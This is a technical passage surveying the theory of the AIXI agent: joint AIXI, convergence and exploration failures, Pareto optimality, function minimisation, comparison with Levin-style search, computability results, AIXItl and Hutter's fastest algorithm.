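As Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out, $\xi$ is not a conditional probability in the usual sense, because there is no joint distribution of actions and percepts behind it. The forecast for the next percept is

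$$\xi(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)=\frac{\xi(e_{1:k}\,\|\,a_{1:k})}{\xi(e_{<k}\,\|\,a_{<k})},$$

and the denominator doesn't contain $a_k$. In the example, A and B still have probabilities of 4/5 and 1/5 after the agent has chosen R. Only the reward that follows can change them.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* mentions one alternative that Hutter had not been able to rule out. We could treat the actions as part of the data, use a single universal distribution for the whole sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots$, and condition on each action as if we had observed it. This has some appeal because AIXI is modeled as separate from its environment, like a person playing a video game, whereas a real agent runs on hardware inside the world, where the same laws produce both its percepts and its actions.

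Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyse this alternative, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Every program must also predict the actions, and programs that predict them well gain weight.

Suppose one cycle is left in the example with L and R. One joint program, with probability 4/5, combines environment A with an agent that chooses R one time in ten. Another, with probability 1/5, combines B with an agent that chooses R nine times in ten. When joint AIXI considers R, it multiplies 4/5 by 0.1 and 1/5 by 0.9, which gives 0.08 and 0.18. The probability of B rises from 0.2 to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. R now appears to be worth 0.69, more than the 0.6 for L, so joint AIXI chooses R. AIXI keeps the probability of B at 0.2 and chooses L.

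If we saw somebody else who might know the environment choose R, we would have good reason to suspect B. Joint AIXI draws the same inference from its own action while it is still choosing. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what taking it would indicate about the world. They also define an intermediate mixture that uses only each joint program's predictions about percepts and updates the weights on percepts alone. In the example, this returns the probabilities to 4/5 and 1/5. They show that this mixture dominates both AIXI's mixture and the joint mixture.

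Joint AIXI can also fail to learn an extremely simple environment, where each percept is a single bit that repeats the action just taken. AIXI learns this environment easily because a short program can copy its input to its output. For joint AIXI, the environment poses the problem of repeated bits that Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane studied. Wyeth and Hutter use their result to show that for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the whole record of percepts shrinks to zero.

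Such a sequence of actions has to be incomputable, but AIXI's own actions are incomputable too, so this doesn't rule out AIXI producing one. Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary picks the actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce a harmful sequence by itself. As with the repeated bits, normalising fixes the failure in deterministic environments, but it is an open question whether it also does so in environments that involve chance.

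Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found another way to model an agent as part of its own world. They added machines that can consult a "reflective" oracle to the set of hypotheses, so that the agent is one of the machines it considers possible. Its actions then no longer come from outside the hypotheses, so there is no reason to treat them as if an adversary chose them. Wyeth and Hutter think this neatly resolves the problems they found in joint AIXI.

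### Good forecasts, but only for the actions taken

In 2000 Hutter expected AIXI to be universally optimal, meaning that no other program could learn or solve problems in significantly fewer cycles. He called this his main claim but had no proof. By definition, no other policy has a higher expected reward under the mixture, so *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes AIXI as Bayes-optimal. But the agent receives its rewards from the true environment $\mu$, so we also want to know how much reward it gets there.

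The convergence theorem also applies to AIXI's forecasts. For every sequence of actions, $\xi(e\,\|\,a)$ is at least $2^{-k}\mu(e\,\|\,a)$, where $k$ is the length in bits of the description of $\mu$. The expected total squared error in the probabilities of the percepts received is therefore again at most about $0.35k$. This bound holds however the actions are chosen, just as the bound for operator induction held regardless of who chose the questions. Hutter calls the actions "pure spectators" in this proof.

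The 2000 paper extends the result to forecasts a limited number of cycles ahead. Hutter (2011), in *Universal Learning Theory*, says convergence also holds with no limit on how far ahead we forecast.

However, the theorem covers only the history the agent actually produces. Leike and Hutter explain that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions, but in general not the value of actions it doesn't take.

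The example with L and R shows how much reward this can cost. Suppose that instead of a fixed last cycle, the agent has a probability of 0.8 of surviving each cycle, so that it expects to live for five more, including the present one. Always choosing L is then worth $0.6\times5=3$. Trying R first is worth

$$\tfrac15\times5+\tfrac45\times0.6\times4=2.92,$$

so the agent chooses L. If it survives, the next cycle presents exactly the same choice, and it chooses L again. In environment B it goes on collecting 0.6 when it could have had 1, even if it happens to survive for a million cycles. All its forecasts about its own rewards are exactly right, and its total squared error is zero.

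In sequence prediction, we see the next symbol whatever we predicted, so we can correct a wrong forecast. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, but to choose the best action it also needs accurate forecasts for the actions it rejects. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls an environment "uniform" if the forecasts for untried actions are never much worse than those for the actions taken. In uniform environments, AIXI's choices converge to the best ones, at least if it plans a limited number of cycles ahead and we disregard mistakes that lose almost no reward. Hutter concedes that some environments we care about are not uniform.

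### Why the bound on lost reward fails

Acting on Solomonoff's predictions leads to little more loss than acting on the true probabilities, and the extra loss depends on the environment only through $k$ and the best achievable loss. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* uses two examples to show that no agent can have a comparable guarantee.

In the first example, which Hutter calls HeavenHell, the first action determines all later rewards. In one environment, action 0 leads to a reward of 1 in every cycle and action 1 leads to a reward of 0 forever. In the other, the rewards are swapped. Both environments have short descriptions. An agent that doesn't know which one it is in must choose its first action without any evidence, and either choice leads to no reward in one of them. This problem isn't specific to AIXI, because no other agent does better in both.

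In the second example, the agent can recover from its mistakes but learns very little from each one. There are $N$ possible actions, like the combinations of a lock. One gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, so any agent may need $N-1$ failures to find the right one. With a million combinations, it takes about 20 bits to specify the right one, so a guarantee that depends only on description length has to allow about $2^{20}$ errors. A predictor that receives the correct bit after each guess would make about 20 errors, because each wrong guess can eliminate half of the remaining possibilities rather than just one combination.

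Observations can make up for this. Suppose the agent has seen enough after some cycles to reduce the description of the right combination to three bits. It then needs at most eight more attempts, up to a constant factor. More generally, a bound of $2^k$ can become useful if we replace $k$ with the complexity of the environment given the history so far. The history helps the agent in the same way that side information helps a search, except that the agent may have to act to obtain the information.

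Hutter couldn't prove a good error bound for AIXI even on sequence prediction. In this task, the agent guesses the next bit of a computable sequence and receives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. For a version that considers only the next reward, he shows that the number of errors is at most of order $2^K$, where $K$ is the complexity of the sequence. The reward reveals the correct bit, and he suspected that the true number of errors is proportional to $K$, but his proof guarantees only that each error eliminates one program.

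### When somebody could have learned

There are environments in which every agent fails, so it is more reasonable to ask that AIXI learn whenever learning is possible. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* reports a result of this kind from 2002. A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if, in every environment of the class, its average reward per cycle approaches the best possible average as the lifetime $m$ grows. If such a policy exists, an agent that maximises expected reward under a mixture over that class is also self-optimising.

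The reason is short. Let $\Delta_\nu$ be the amount by which the mixture agent's average reward falls short of the best possible in environment $\nu$, and let $\tilde\Delta_\nu$ be the shortfall of the policy that we know can learn. No policy has a smaller weighted shortfall than the mixture agent, so

$$w_\mu\Delta_\mu\le\sum_\nu w_\nu\Delta_\nu\le\sum_\nu w_\nu\tilde\Delta_\nu.$$

The right side tends to zero as $m$ grows. The weight $w_\mu$ of the true environment is positive and doesn't change, so $\Delta_\mu$ also tends to zero.

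With L and R, the policy "try R once, then keep the better action" loses 0.6 in A and nothing in B, so its weighted shortfall per cycle is $0.48/m$. Dividing by B's weight of 1/5 shows that the mixture agent's shortfall in B is at most $2.4/m$. An agent that always chose L would fall short by 0.4 in every cycle of B. This satisfies the bound only up to $m=6$, which is also the point beyond which exploring increases expected total reward.

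Classes with a self-optimising policy include prediction problems, classification, repeated games and bandits (where the agent repeatedly picks one of several slot machines with unknown odds). They also include environments with finitely many states, provided that the agent can always get from any state to any other.

Each of these results applies to an agent whose mixture covers only the class in question. AIXI's mixture covers all computable environments, including HeavenHell, so no policy is self-optimising for the whole class and the theorem doesn't apply. The horizon also has to grow with the lifetime. As we saw, an agent that always expects five more cycles may never try R, even though A and B form a class in which learning is easy.

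*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports a conjecture that AIXI's behaviour would almost surely converge to the optimum in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter credit Laurent Orseau with disproving this. Some universal priors make the failure to converge far worse by discouraging exploration altogether.

One remedy is to add an exploration rule such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to the current probabilities and follows the best policy for that environment for a while. In the example with L and R, it would draw B one time in five and try R, however short its horizon. But the agent would no longer maximise expected reward under the mixture. With one cycle left, it would sometimes choose R, for an expected reward of 0.2 instead of 0.6.

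### Pareto optimality

Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average reward than AIXI, because every environment has a positive weight, but AIXI has the highest weighted average by definition.

Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent, but not a sufficient one. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose a rival policy does better than a given policy in some environment. The two must act differently after some history that both can reach. That history can be extended into a computable environment that first produces the same percepts, then gives a reward of 1 in every cycle if the agent acts as the first policy does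 after that history, and 0 if it doesn't. The rival does worse in this environment, so it isn't at least as good as the first policy in every environment. Pareto optimality is therefore no reason to prefer AIXI to an agent that repeats the same action forever.

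## AIXI and guided search on the same problem

AIXI and guided search both use a universal distribution with side information. The ideal guide for a search, $m(x\mid y)$, adds up the weights of the programs that print the candidate $x$ when given the problem $y$ as input. For an agent that lives for a single cycle, AIXI's mixture $\xi(e\,\|\,a)$ adds up the weights of the programs that print the percept $e$ when given the action $a$ as input. The two formulas are the same, apart from technicalities about when a program has finished its output. In a search, $y$ is given and we choose which $x$ to test, so a high $m(x\mid y)$ is a reason to test $x$ early. AIXI instead chooses the input $a$, and the environment determines $e$. A high probability for $e$ is a reason to expect it, but AIXI still has to compare the rewards that different actions are likely to bring.

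| | Guided search | AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Side information | the problem, and often earlier solutions | the agent's actions |
| Objects with weights | candidate solutions | programs that could be the environment |
| Goal | a candidate that passes the check | the highest expected total reward |
| Cost | computing time, including tests | cycles and lost reward |
| Effect of a failed test | the search moves on to other candidates | environments that predicted success drop out |

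Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, calls a search bias-optimal if it takes at most time $t/p$ to solve any problem that has a solution with test time $t$ and probability $p$. The definition takes the probabilities as given and doesn't cover rewards or what happens after the search.

Schmidhuber uses two boxes to show what a search can miss. In trial $n$, the left box contains $100n$ Swiss francs and the right box $2^n$, and the agent may open only one. "Always open the left box" is the best policy for the first nine trials, so a good search would return it. But the right box contains more from the tenth trial onward. A good reinforcement learner should work out how the amounts grow and switch in time.

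But the learner would need some evidence about the right box. Opening it in the first three trials costs 98 + 196 + 292 = 586 francs. If three trials are enough for the learner to recognise the doubling, it gains 24 francs by opening the right box in the tenth trial and 948 in the eleventh, which more than repays the cost. AIXI would weigh this cost against the later gain if it had enough trials left.

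Some agents give weights to policies as well as environments. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes *Self-AIXI* as a learning-based approximation to AIXI. Self-AIXI keeps a mixture of policies and gives more weight to those that accurately predict its own actions. Each policy is a candidate solution, as in program search, but it gains weight by resembling the agent's existing behavior rather than by passing a check.

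### Minimising an unknown function

Function minimisation is the problem in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that most resembles a search. In each cycle, the agent submits a test point $y_k$ and the environment returns the value $z_k=f(y_k)$. The goal is to find small values in as few tests as possible. Hutter's examples of $f$ include the cost of producing a car to a given design and the electrical resistance of a material. Another is how little a particular person likes a painting, a function nobody can write down.

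Hutter replaces the unknown distribution over functions with a universal mixture:

$$\xi(z_{1:n}\,\|\,y_{1:n})=\sum_{q:\,q(y_i)=z_i\text{ for all }i\le n}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Each program $q$ reads one test point and prints one value. If the agent has seen $f(0)=9$ and $f(1)=4$, the programs for $(y-3)^2$ and $9-5y$ both remain in the sum. They predict 0 and −6 at $y=3$, so testing that point eliminates at least one of them.

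The sum above only requires checking each program at the points the agent has tested. Giving each whole function a weight would require knowing which programs return a value at every point, which no program can determine because of the halting problem.

This is close to operator induction, with test points as questions and values as answers, except that the agent chooses the questions. It is also slightly narrower than AIXI's general mixture, whose programs can read all earlier test points and may return a different value when the agent repeats one. Hutter doesn't expect the difference to matter much, since the rule that the same point always has the same value is a short one to learn.

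### Why greedy choice stalls

A greedy agent always submits the point with the lowest expected value. Hutter's example has two points, 0 and 1, each with a value of 1, 2, 3 or 4, and all 16 possible functions are equally probable. Both points initially have an expected value of 2.5. Suppose the agent submits 0 first and gets a 2. The other point still has an expected value of 2.5, so the agent submits 0 in every later cycle, even though there is a one in four chance that $f(1)=1$.

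To see when a test of the other point pays, suppose that $n$ cycles remain and the agent wants the smallest possible sum of values. Staying at 0 gives $2n$. If the agent tests 1 once and then keeps the better point, the first value is 2.5 on average and each later one is $\tfrac14\times1+\tfrac34\times2=1.75$. The expected sum is

$$2.5+1.75\,(n-1),$$

which is below $2n$ if $n$ is greater than 3. With ten cycles left, the test reduces the expected sum from 20 to 18.25.

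Greedy choice is good enough for sequence prediction, where the feedback doesn't depend on the guess.

### What counts as a good result

The agent could aim for a good last value, a good average or one good value at any time. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* distinguishes four variants for a run of $T$ cycles:

| Variant | Quantity to minimise | Behaviour |
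|---|---|---|
| Final | $z_T$ | tests new points, then submits the best one in the last cycle |
| Sum | $z_1+\dots+z_T$ | tests a new point only if enough cycles remain to repay the cost |
| Exponential | $\sum_k e^{\gamma(k-T)}z_k$ | lies between the final and sum variants |
| Minimum | the smallest $z_k$ | Hutter expects it to resemble the final variant |

In the example with two points, suppose two cycles remain after the agent has seen $f(0)=2$. The final variant tests the point 1, because this lowers the expected last value from 2 to 1.75. The sum variant stays at 0, because testing 1 would raise the expected total from 4 to 4.25. Hutter thinks the final variant suits most applications. For paintings he suggests the sum variant, presumably because the person has to look at every one.

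He proves that the agent never stops looking for better points if it has enough cycles. Suppose it has settled on the best point so far. Let $g$ be the average improvement from an untested point, counting worse points as zero, and let $l$ be the average loss, counting better points as zero. The agent suffers the loss once but can keep an improvement for all $n$ remaining cycles, so the test is worthwhile if $ng>l$. In the example, $g$ is 1/4 and $l$ is 3/4, which again gives $n>3$. The universal mixture gives every possible improvement some probability, so $g$ is positive and a large enough $n$ always justifies another test.

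AIXI in its general form has trouble with the final variant because all rewards before the last cycle are zero. AIXI receives the values $z_k$, but it has no evidence that the last reward will depend on the last value until that reward arrives and the run is over. If it has to minimise 50 functions in a row with 20 cycles each, it gets 50 informative rewards and can learn what to do. The sum variant works from the start because every cycle has the reward $-z_k$.

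### What Hutter claims, and a limit he later helped to prove

An agent that knows the distribution $\mu$ of functions achieves the best result by definition. If the agent uses the universal mixture instead, Hutter expected the loss from not knowing $\mu$ to stay within a reasonable bound. He also expected this agent to balance exploration and exploitation in a universally optimal way, but he had no rigorous results on the quality of its guesses.

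Function minimisation has no traps like HeavenHell, because a bad test doesn't change $f$. But it includes the combination lock, as a function that is 0 at one of $N$ points and 1 everywhere else.

In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016), Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter studied how much such functions matter on average. According to the original No Free Lunch theorem, if all functions on a finite set are equally probable, no method of choosing new test points beats random choice. They instead weight each function by $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its complexity given the possible points and values. They prove that there is then a free lunch, meaning that some methods do better than others. But under weak assumptions, no computable method does much better than random choice, and for one common measure of performance this limit also applies to incomputable methods.

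The lock shows how such a limit can arise. Describing one of these functions takes about $\log_2 N$ bits for the position of the special point, plus some fixed number of bits $c$. Each function therefore has a weight of about $2^{-c}/N$ or more, and all $N$ together have at least about $2^{-c}$. Finding the special point takes about $N/2$ tests on average, so the average over all functions is at least roughly

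$$2^{-c}\,\frac N2.$$

If $c$ is 10, this is about 490 tests for a million points and 490,000 for a billion. A preference for simple functions reduces the average by at most a constant factor here, because a lock is a fairly simple function whatever its combination.

In problems at the other extreme, the agent knows $f$ and only has to compute. In the travelling salesman problem, $f$ is the length of a route. An agent that knows the distances submits the shortest route in its first cycle, because AIXI's formula ignores the computation needed to search through all routes internally. Hutter calls this "simply an overkill" and acknowledges that it contributes nothing to solving the problem, since it replaces a hard computation with an incomputable agent.

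The same is true of factoring. Once AIXI has learned from earlier problems that it gets a reward for any proper factor of the displayed number, it submits one in a single cycle, however long the number is. In the earlier example, Levin search needed about $10^{20}$ years to find the smaller factor of a 60-digit number without a library. AIXI is therefore a useful ideal when the difficulty is missing information about $f$, but not when the difficulty is computation, because AIXI assumes unlimited computing power.

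### Learning from examples

In supervised learning, a teacher gives examples with the correct answers. Hutter's version for AIXI mixes complete pairs, such as a chess position and a good move, with unanswered questions. The agent replies to each question and gets a reward of 1 if the reply is correct.

AIXI has no separate mechanism for learning from examples, but Hutter argues that it would learn to use them. The question-answer pairs are part of its percepts, so the short programs that reproduce them must contain the relation between the two, whether or not AIXI has earned any rewards. AIXI then has to learn from the rewards only that it should apply this relation to the open question, and a program that does so needs only a fixed number of additional bits.

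Suppose the relation takes 1,000 bits to describe and each question has 1,000 equally probable answers. An example can supply about ten bits, so 100 examples may be enough. If the agent gets only rewards and guesses at random, it is right about once in a thousand attempts, and each reward supplies about 0.011 bits on average. At that rate it would need nearly 90,000 attempts, although the rate would rise as its guesses improved. Chess has a similar difficulty, because the result of a game (win, loss or draw) supplies at most $\log_23$, or about 1.6 bits.

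Hutter presents this as motivation rather than proof, and he assumes for simplicity that the relation is fixed and the examples are independent. The argument also depends on the questions being easy to model. AIXI receives the questions as percepts, so its programs have to reproduce them along with the answers, which operator induction doesn't require. If the questions are films, this is as demanding as Solomonoff's joint model. Function minimisation avoids this difficulty because the test points are the agent's own actions.

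Operator induction returns a probability for every possible answer, while AIXI has to submit a single answer. If only the current question matters, AIXI submits the most probable answer. If many questions remain, it may submit a different one because it would learn more from the reward.

### Submitting a candidate as an action

We can describe program search as an environment for AIXI. Each action submits a candidate program, and the environment tests it and returns a reward of 1 if it passes or 0 if it fails. We assume that exactly one candidate passes, that the agent learns from a failure only that this candidate is wrong, and that it can resubmit the successful candidate for another reward in every remaining cycle.

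Let $w_s$ be the posterior weight of candidate $s$, the share of AIXI's mixture that belongs to environments where $s$ passes. Until the first success, the agent sees nothing but failures, so its policy amounts to a list $s_1,s_2,\dots$ of candidates to try. If $s_i$ is the right one, the agent collects a reward in cycle $i$ and in every later cycle up to $m$. When the lifetime is long enough to try the whole list, the expected total is

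$$\sum_i w_{s_i}\,(m-i+1).$$

If a candidate comes directly before one with a larger weight, swapping the two raises this sum by the difference between their weights. We can therefore improve any list that isn't in order of decreasing weight, so AIXI tries the candidates in that order. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and ten cycles, this order gives an expected reward of 9.3, while the reverse order gives 8.7.

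The agent has a reason to start with the most probable candidate only because the reward repeats. If a success were rewarded only once, the agent would expect a total reward of 1 from any order of the three candidates, since it has time to try them all.

If several candidates could pass, the weights can add up to more than one. AIXI can still compare them, but a search can't use them directly as the fractions of its time to spend on each candidate.

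If failures do carry information, the order can change. Suppose the agent has to guess a number from 1 to 7, and after a wrong guess it learns whether the guess was too high or too low. The number 7 has a probability of 0.16 and the others have 0.14 each. The agent needs at least 2.96 guesses on average if it starts with 7, but can average 2.44 if it starts with 4. With enough cycles left, AIXI would start with 4, whereas a search that follows the initial probabilities would start with 7.

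AIXI receives the problem $y$ as a percept, so only programs that print $y$ contribute to its weights. To weight a candidate $s$, it divides the weight of the programs that print $y$ and reward $s$ by the weight of all programs that print $y$. This is closer to conditioning a joint distribution on $y$ than to using an ideal guide $m(s\mid y)$, whose programs read $y$ from a tape. Even where the two sets of weights agree up to a constant factor, that factor may reverse the order of two candidates with similar weights.

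### When tests take different times

So far, every test has taken one cycle. Now suppose exactly one of two candidates works. A works with probability 0.6 and takes 100 seconds to test, while B works with probability 0.4 and takes one second. If AIXI still gets the result of either test in the next cycle, it tries A first.

| Order | Expected cycles | Expected seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4 | 100 + 0.4 × 1 = 100.4 |
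| B, then A | 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.6 | 1 + 0.6 × 100 = 61 |

The rule of largest $p/t$ puts B first, because $p/t$ is 0.4 for B and 0.006 for A, and this saves 39 seconds on average. Each method's order is optimal for the quantity that method minimises.

Levin search comes close to the better time even when the tests' running times are unknown. If it gives A 60 percent of the computer's time and B 40 percent, B finishes after 2.5 seconds. If B fails and A then gets all the time, A finishes after 101 seconds. The expected time is 61.6 seconds.

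We can make AIXI take search time into account by including a clock in the environment. Let each cycle last one second, so that a test of A takes 100 cycles, during which the agent's other actions have no effect. The agent gets a reward of 1 per second once a candidate passes. Over 1,000 seconds, trying A first gives an expected reward of 1,000 − 100.4 = 899.6, and trying B first gives 939. An agent that knows the test times therefore starts with B. More generally, if the agent has time for all the tests, maximising this reward is the same as minimising the expected search time, so the $p/t$ rule follows.

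A deadline can reverse the order again. Suppose the agent has 100 seconds and gets a single reward if it has found a solution by then. It can test A for a 0.6 chance of success or B for a 0.4 chance, but it doesn't have time for both. A is the better choice. The $p/t$ rule applies when every additional second carries the same penalty.

If AIXI isn't given the test times, it has to learn them like any other property of the environment. We could also let it interrupt tests, so that each action runs one candidate for one more second. Levin search would then be one of AIXI's available policies, so AIXI would do at least as well as Levin search on average over its own mixture, though not necessarily in the actual environment.

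The clock also doesn't count the time AIXI spends computing. If A and B are programs whose code AIXI has seen, and it has learned how the environment runs and checks them, its mixture predicts both results with near certainty before the first test, instead of assigning probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The example therefore works as stated only if the results depend on something AIXI can't calculate from what it knows, such as the outcome of a chemical experiment.

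Schmidhuber proposes an agent that limits its own computing and contains two copies of OOPS. In each cycle, the first copy spends a fixed amount of time searching for a better model of the environment. The second then searches for a program whose actions lead to more reward according to that model, and the agent carries out the first of these actions. These two guided searches replace the sums and maxima in AIXI's formula. Schmidhuber doesn't claim that this is always the best way to spend limited time.

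### Theorems, translations and analogies

Some of the link between AIXI and guided search has been proved. Their distributions are both universal mixtures over programs that read side information, and the same dominance argument works for both. Hutter also proves that an agent that knows $\mu$ selects the same test points whether we state the problem as function minimisation or as an environment with rewards. The order by posterior weight can also be proved under the assumptions about rewards and failures.

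Program search can be restated as a special case of AIXI's problem if early success is rewarded and there is a single right candidate, but the agent can't calculate which one it is. Failures must also be uninformative, and all tests must take equally long unless we add a clock. Hutter's step from a known $\mu$ to the universal mixture is less secure than this restatement, because it relies on his expectation that little reward is lost.

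AIXI can be called a guided search only by analogy. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* suggests regarding AIXI's alternating sums and maxima as a heuristic search, with $\xi$ as the heuristic. But a heuristic normally saves time by steering a search away from unpromising branches, whereas AIXI's formula evaluates every branch, however small its weight. AIXI therefore has no counterpart to the bound of $2t/p$ for Levin search.

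## Computable versions of AIXI

To follow AIXI's formula, a computer would have to compute the total weight of all the environment programs that fit a history, which is impossible, and then evaluate every possible future, which is possible in principle but takes an enormous amount of computation. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how far from computable the agent is and which changes to its definition bring it closer.

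### How incomputable AIXI is

No program computes AIXI's actions, whatever the reference machine. If one did, a computable environment could run it alongside the agent, giving a reward of 0 as long as the agent's actions match the program's and a reward of 1 in every cycle after the first mismatch.

AIXI learns to predict its own rewards, so the reward it expects from following the program approaches zero. But the hostile environment has fitted all the evidence, so its weight in the mixture is still at least its starting weight. If that starting weight is $2^{-20}$, the expected reward from deviating is at least about a millionth of the maximum. Once AIXI expects less than that from following the program, it deviates, so the program doesn't compute AIXI's actions.

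*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* had made the weaker claim that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action. Leike and Hutter found two obstacles to this.

Ties are one reason the guesses at the best action may never settle. If two actions are both worth exactly 0.7, the approximations to their values converge, but which approximation is higher may keep changing forever. This is nearly harmless, because after some time the action with the highest approximation is always one of the best. If we accept any action whose value is within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best, we can switch only when another action leads by a clear margin, and the guesses then settle.

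The other obstacle affects agents with no last cycle, which give later rewards less weight. Hutter originally defined their value as the limit, as $m$ grows, of the expected reward from all histories that last until cycle $m$. Because some programs in the mixture stop producing percepts, raising $m$ adds new rewards but also removes histories that have ended, along with the rewards already collected in them. For example, if one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward, the agent prefers the second action under this definition.

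Leike and Hutter instead weight each reward by the probability that the agent receives it. Raising $m$ then never lowers the total, which is enough to make the value limit computable. In the table, "one level higher" means that a program could converge to the answer if it had access to a solution of the halting problem. "Two levels higher" means that it would also need a solution of the halting problem for programs with that access.

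| | Best action | Action within $\varepsilon$ of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Known computable environment | limit computable | computable |
| AIXI, fixed lifetime | at most one level higher | limit computable |
| AIXI, no last cycle, original definition | at most two levels higher | not limit computable on some reference machines |
| AIXI, no last cycle, revised definition | at most one level higher | limit computable |

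*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restates the general rule that finding the exact best action can be one level harder than approximating its value. These results leave open whether it is a level harder for AIXI with a fixed lifetime, because the proof that ties make the problem harder uses a specially built environment instead of the universal mixture.

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be limit computable to be useful as a guide to practical research. This means that a program can make a series of guesses at the agent's action that eventually converges to the right one. It is a weak requirement, because we never know whether the guesses have converged yet, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* says that convergence is too slow for direct use.

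### AIXItl

The obvious way to make AIXI computable is to include only environment programs of at most $l$ bits that respond within $t$ steps. But the agent would still have to work through every sequence of actions and percepts, and it would be guaranteed to match only other agents that plan this way. In chess, these are brute-force players, which play very badly under a reasonable time limit.

Hutter's AIXItl therefore enumerates policies, which can use any shortcut. In each cycle $k$, a policy $p$ reads the history and prints an action together with a number $w_k$, an estimate of the reward it will collect from then on. AIXItl follows the policy with the highest estimate. To rule out policies that simply print huge numbers, Hutter requires a proof that for every possible history

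$$w_k\le V_k^{p\xi},$$

where the right side is the reward that $p$ would collect on average over AIXI's mixture $\xi$.

We can't compute the right side, but we can prove lower bounds on it. For instance, a policy can run environment programs for a fixed number of steps and count only the rewards found so far. If rewards are never negative, the remaining programs can only add to this total. Hutter doesn't divide by the total weight of the programs that fit the history, because the quotient couldn't be approximated from below. Given enough time, policies of this kind get as close to AIXI's value as we like.

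The algorithm then has four steps:

1. Write out every string of $l_P$ bits and check whether it is a proof that some policy never overestimates its reward. Keep the policies that have such a proof.
2. Discard the policies that are longer than $l$ bits.
3. Run each remaining policy on the history for $t$ steps. If it doesn't finish, set its estimate to 0 and choose an arbitrary action for it.
4. Carry out the action of the policy with the highest estimate, read the next percept and go back to step 3.

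There are fewer than $2^{l+1}$ programs of at most $l$ bits, and each runs for at most $t$ steps, so a cycle takes on the order of $t\cdot2^l$ steps. With $l=30$, which is too few bits for most interesting policies, and $t=10^6$, a cycle could take up to 25 days on a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

The first step takes longer, though AIXItl performs it only once. Checking a string takes on the order of $l_P^2$ steps, and there are $2^{l_P}$ strings. If $l_P$ is 100 bits, checking them all would take about $4\times10^{17}$ years at a billion steps per second. A proof must also be longer than the policy it is about, usually much longer.

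### What AIXItl is better at

Hutter proves that in every cycle, AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as that of any policy within the limits $l$, $t$ and $l_P$. This follows from the construction, because AIXItl picks the highest of these estimates. The theorem does not compare the policies' rewards.

Suppose policy A would collect an average reward of 90 over the mixture, but the highest estimate that can be justified for it is 10. Policy B would collect 50, and its highest justified estimate is 40. AIXItl follows B because B's justified estimate is higher. Hutter doubts that sophisticated policies could find good actions without some kind of justification, but he admits that this justification might not translate into a bound on the reward within a reasonable time. There may also be good policies that never overestimate their reward but for which there is no proof of this, or only a very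 long one.

AIXItl may collect less reward than it estimates. An estimate must not exceed the reward its policy would collect, but it can fall sharply from one cycle to the next for no good reason. Suppose AIXItl is following policy B, and B's estimate drops from 40 to 5 although B would still collect about 50. If another policy has an estimate of 6, AIXItl switches to it and may collect only 6.

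Frequent switching creates another problem because each policy has to continue from a situation that other policies created. Hutter compares this to taking over a stranger's game of chess. Changing players in the middle of a plan may ruin it, though changing them between games is harmless.

The theorem also does not cover policies outside the limits, and it measures reward by AIXI's mixture, so the problems of traps and insufficient exploration remain. Learning does not guide the search either, because AIXItl runs the same policies for the same time in every cycle, whatever has happened so far.

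### Hutter's fastest algorithm

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* refers to another of Hutter's algorithms as an elegant theoretical way to remove the factor $2^l$. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, starts with a program $p^*$ that computes some function, perhaps very slowly, and searches for a faster program that provably computes the same one. Three processes run side by side:

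- The first gets 10 percent of the time and goes through all proofs in order. It looks for proofs that some program $p$ always gives the same output as $p^*$ and takes at most $t_p(x)$ steps on input $x$.
- The second also gets 10 percent. It calculates the bounds $t_p(x)$ for the actual input, dividing its time among them as in Levin search.
- The third gets 80 percent. It runs the program with the lowest bound so far for 1 step, then starts again with 2 steps, then 4, 8 and so on, and changes to a better program when the second process has found one.

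For any program $p$ with such a proof, the total time is at most

$$5\,t_p(x)+d_p\cdot\text{time}_{t_p}(x)+c_p,$$

where $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to calculate the bound. The constants depend on $p$ but not on the input:

$$d_p=40\cdot2^{\ell(p)+\ell(t_p)},\qquad c_p=40\cdot2^{\ell(\text{proof})+1}\cdot O\big(\ell(\text{proof})^2\big).$$

The factor of 5 comes from the third process. It takes at most $4t$ steps to finish a program with bound $t$, for the same reason as a Levin search that restarts with doubled time limits. Since this process gets 80 percent of the time, the total is at most $4t/0.8=5t$. The constant $c_p$ is mostly the time it takes to go through all proofs up to the one we need.

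Hutter uses matrix multiplication as an example. The standard method takes about $2n^3$ steps for two $n\times n$ matrices, and a known faster method takes on the order of $n^{2.81}$. Nobody knew whether a method with about $n^2\log n$ steps existed. If one exists and has a proof, his algorithm is at most about five times slower than that method on large enough matrices, even if nobody ever discovers the method.

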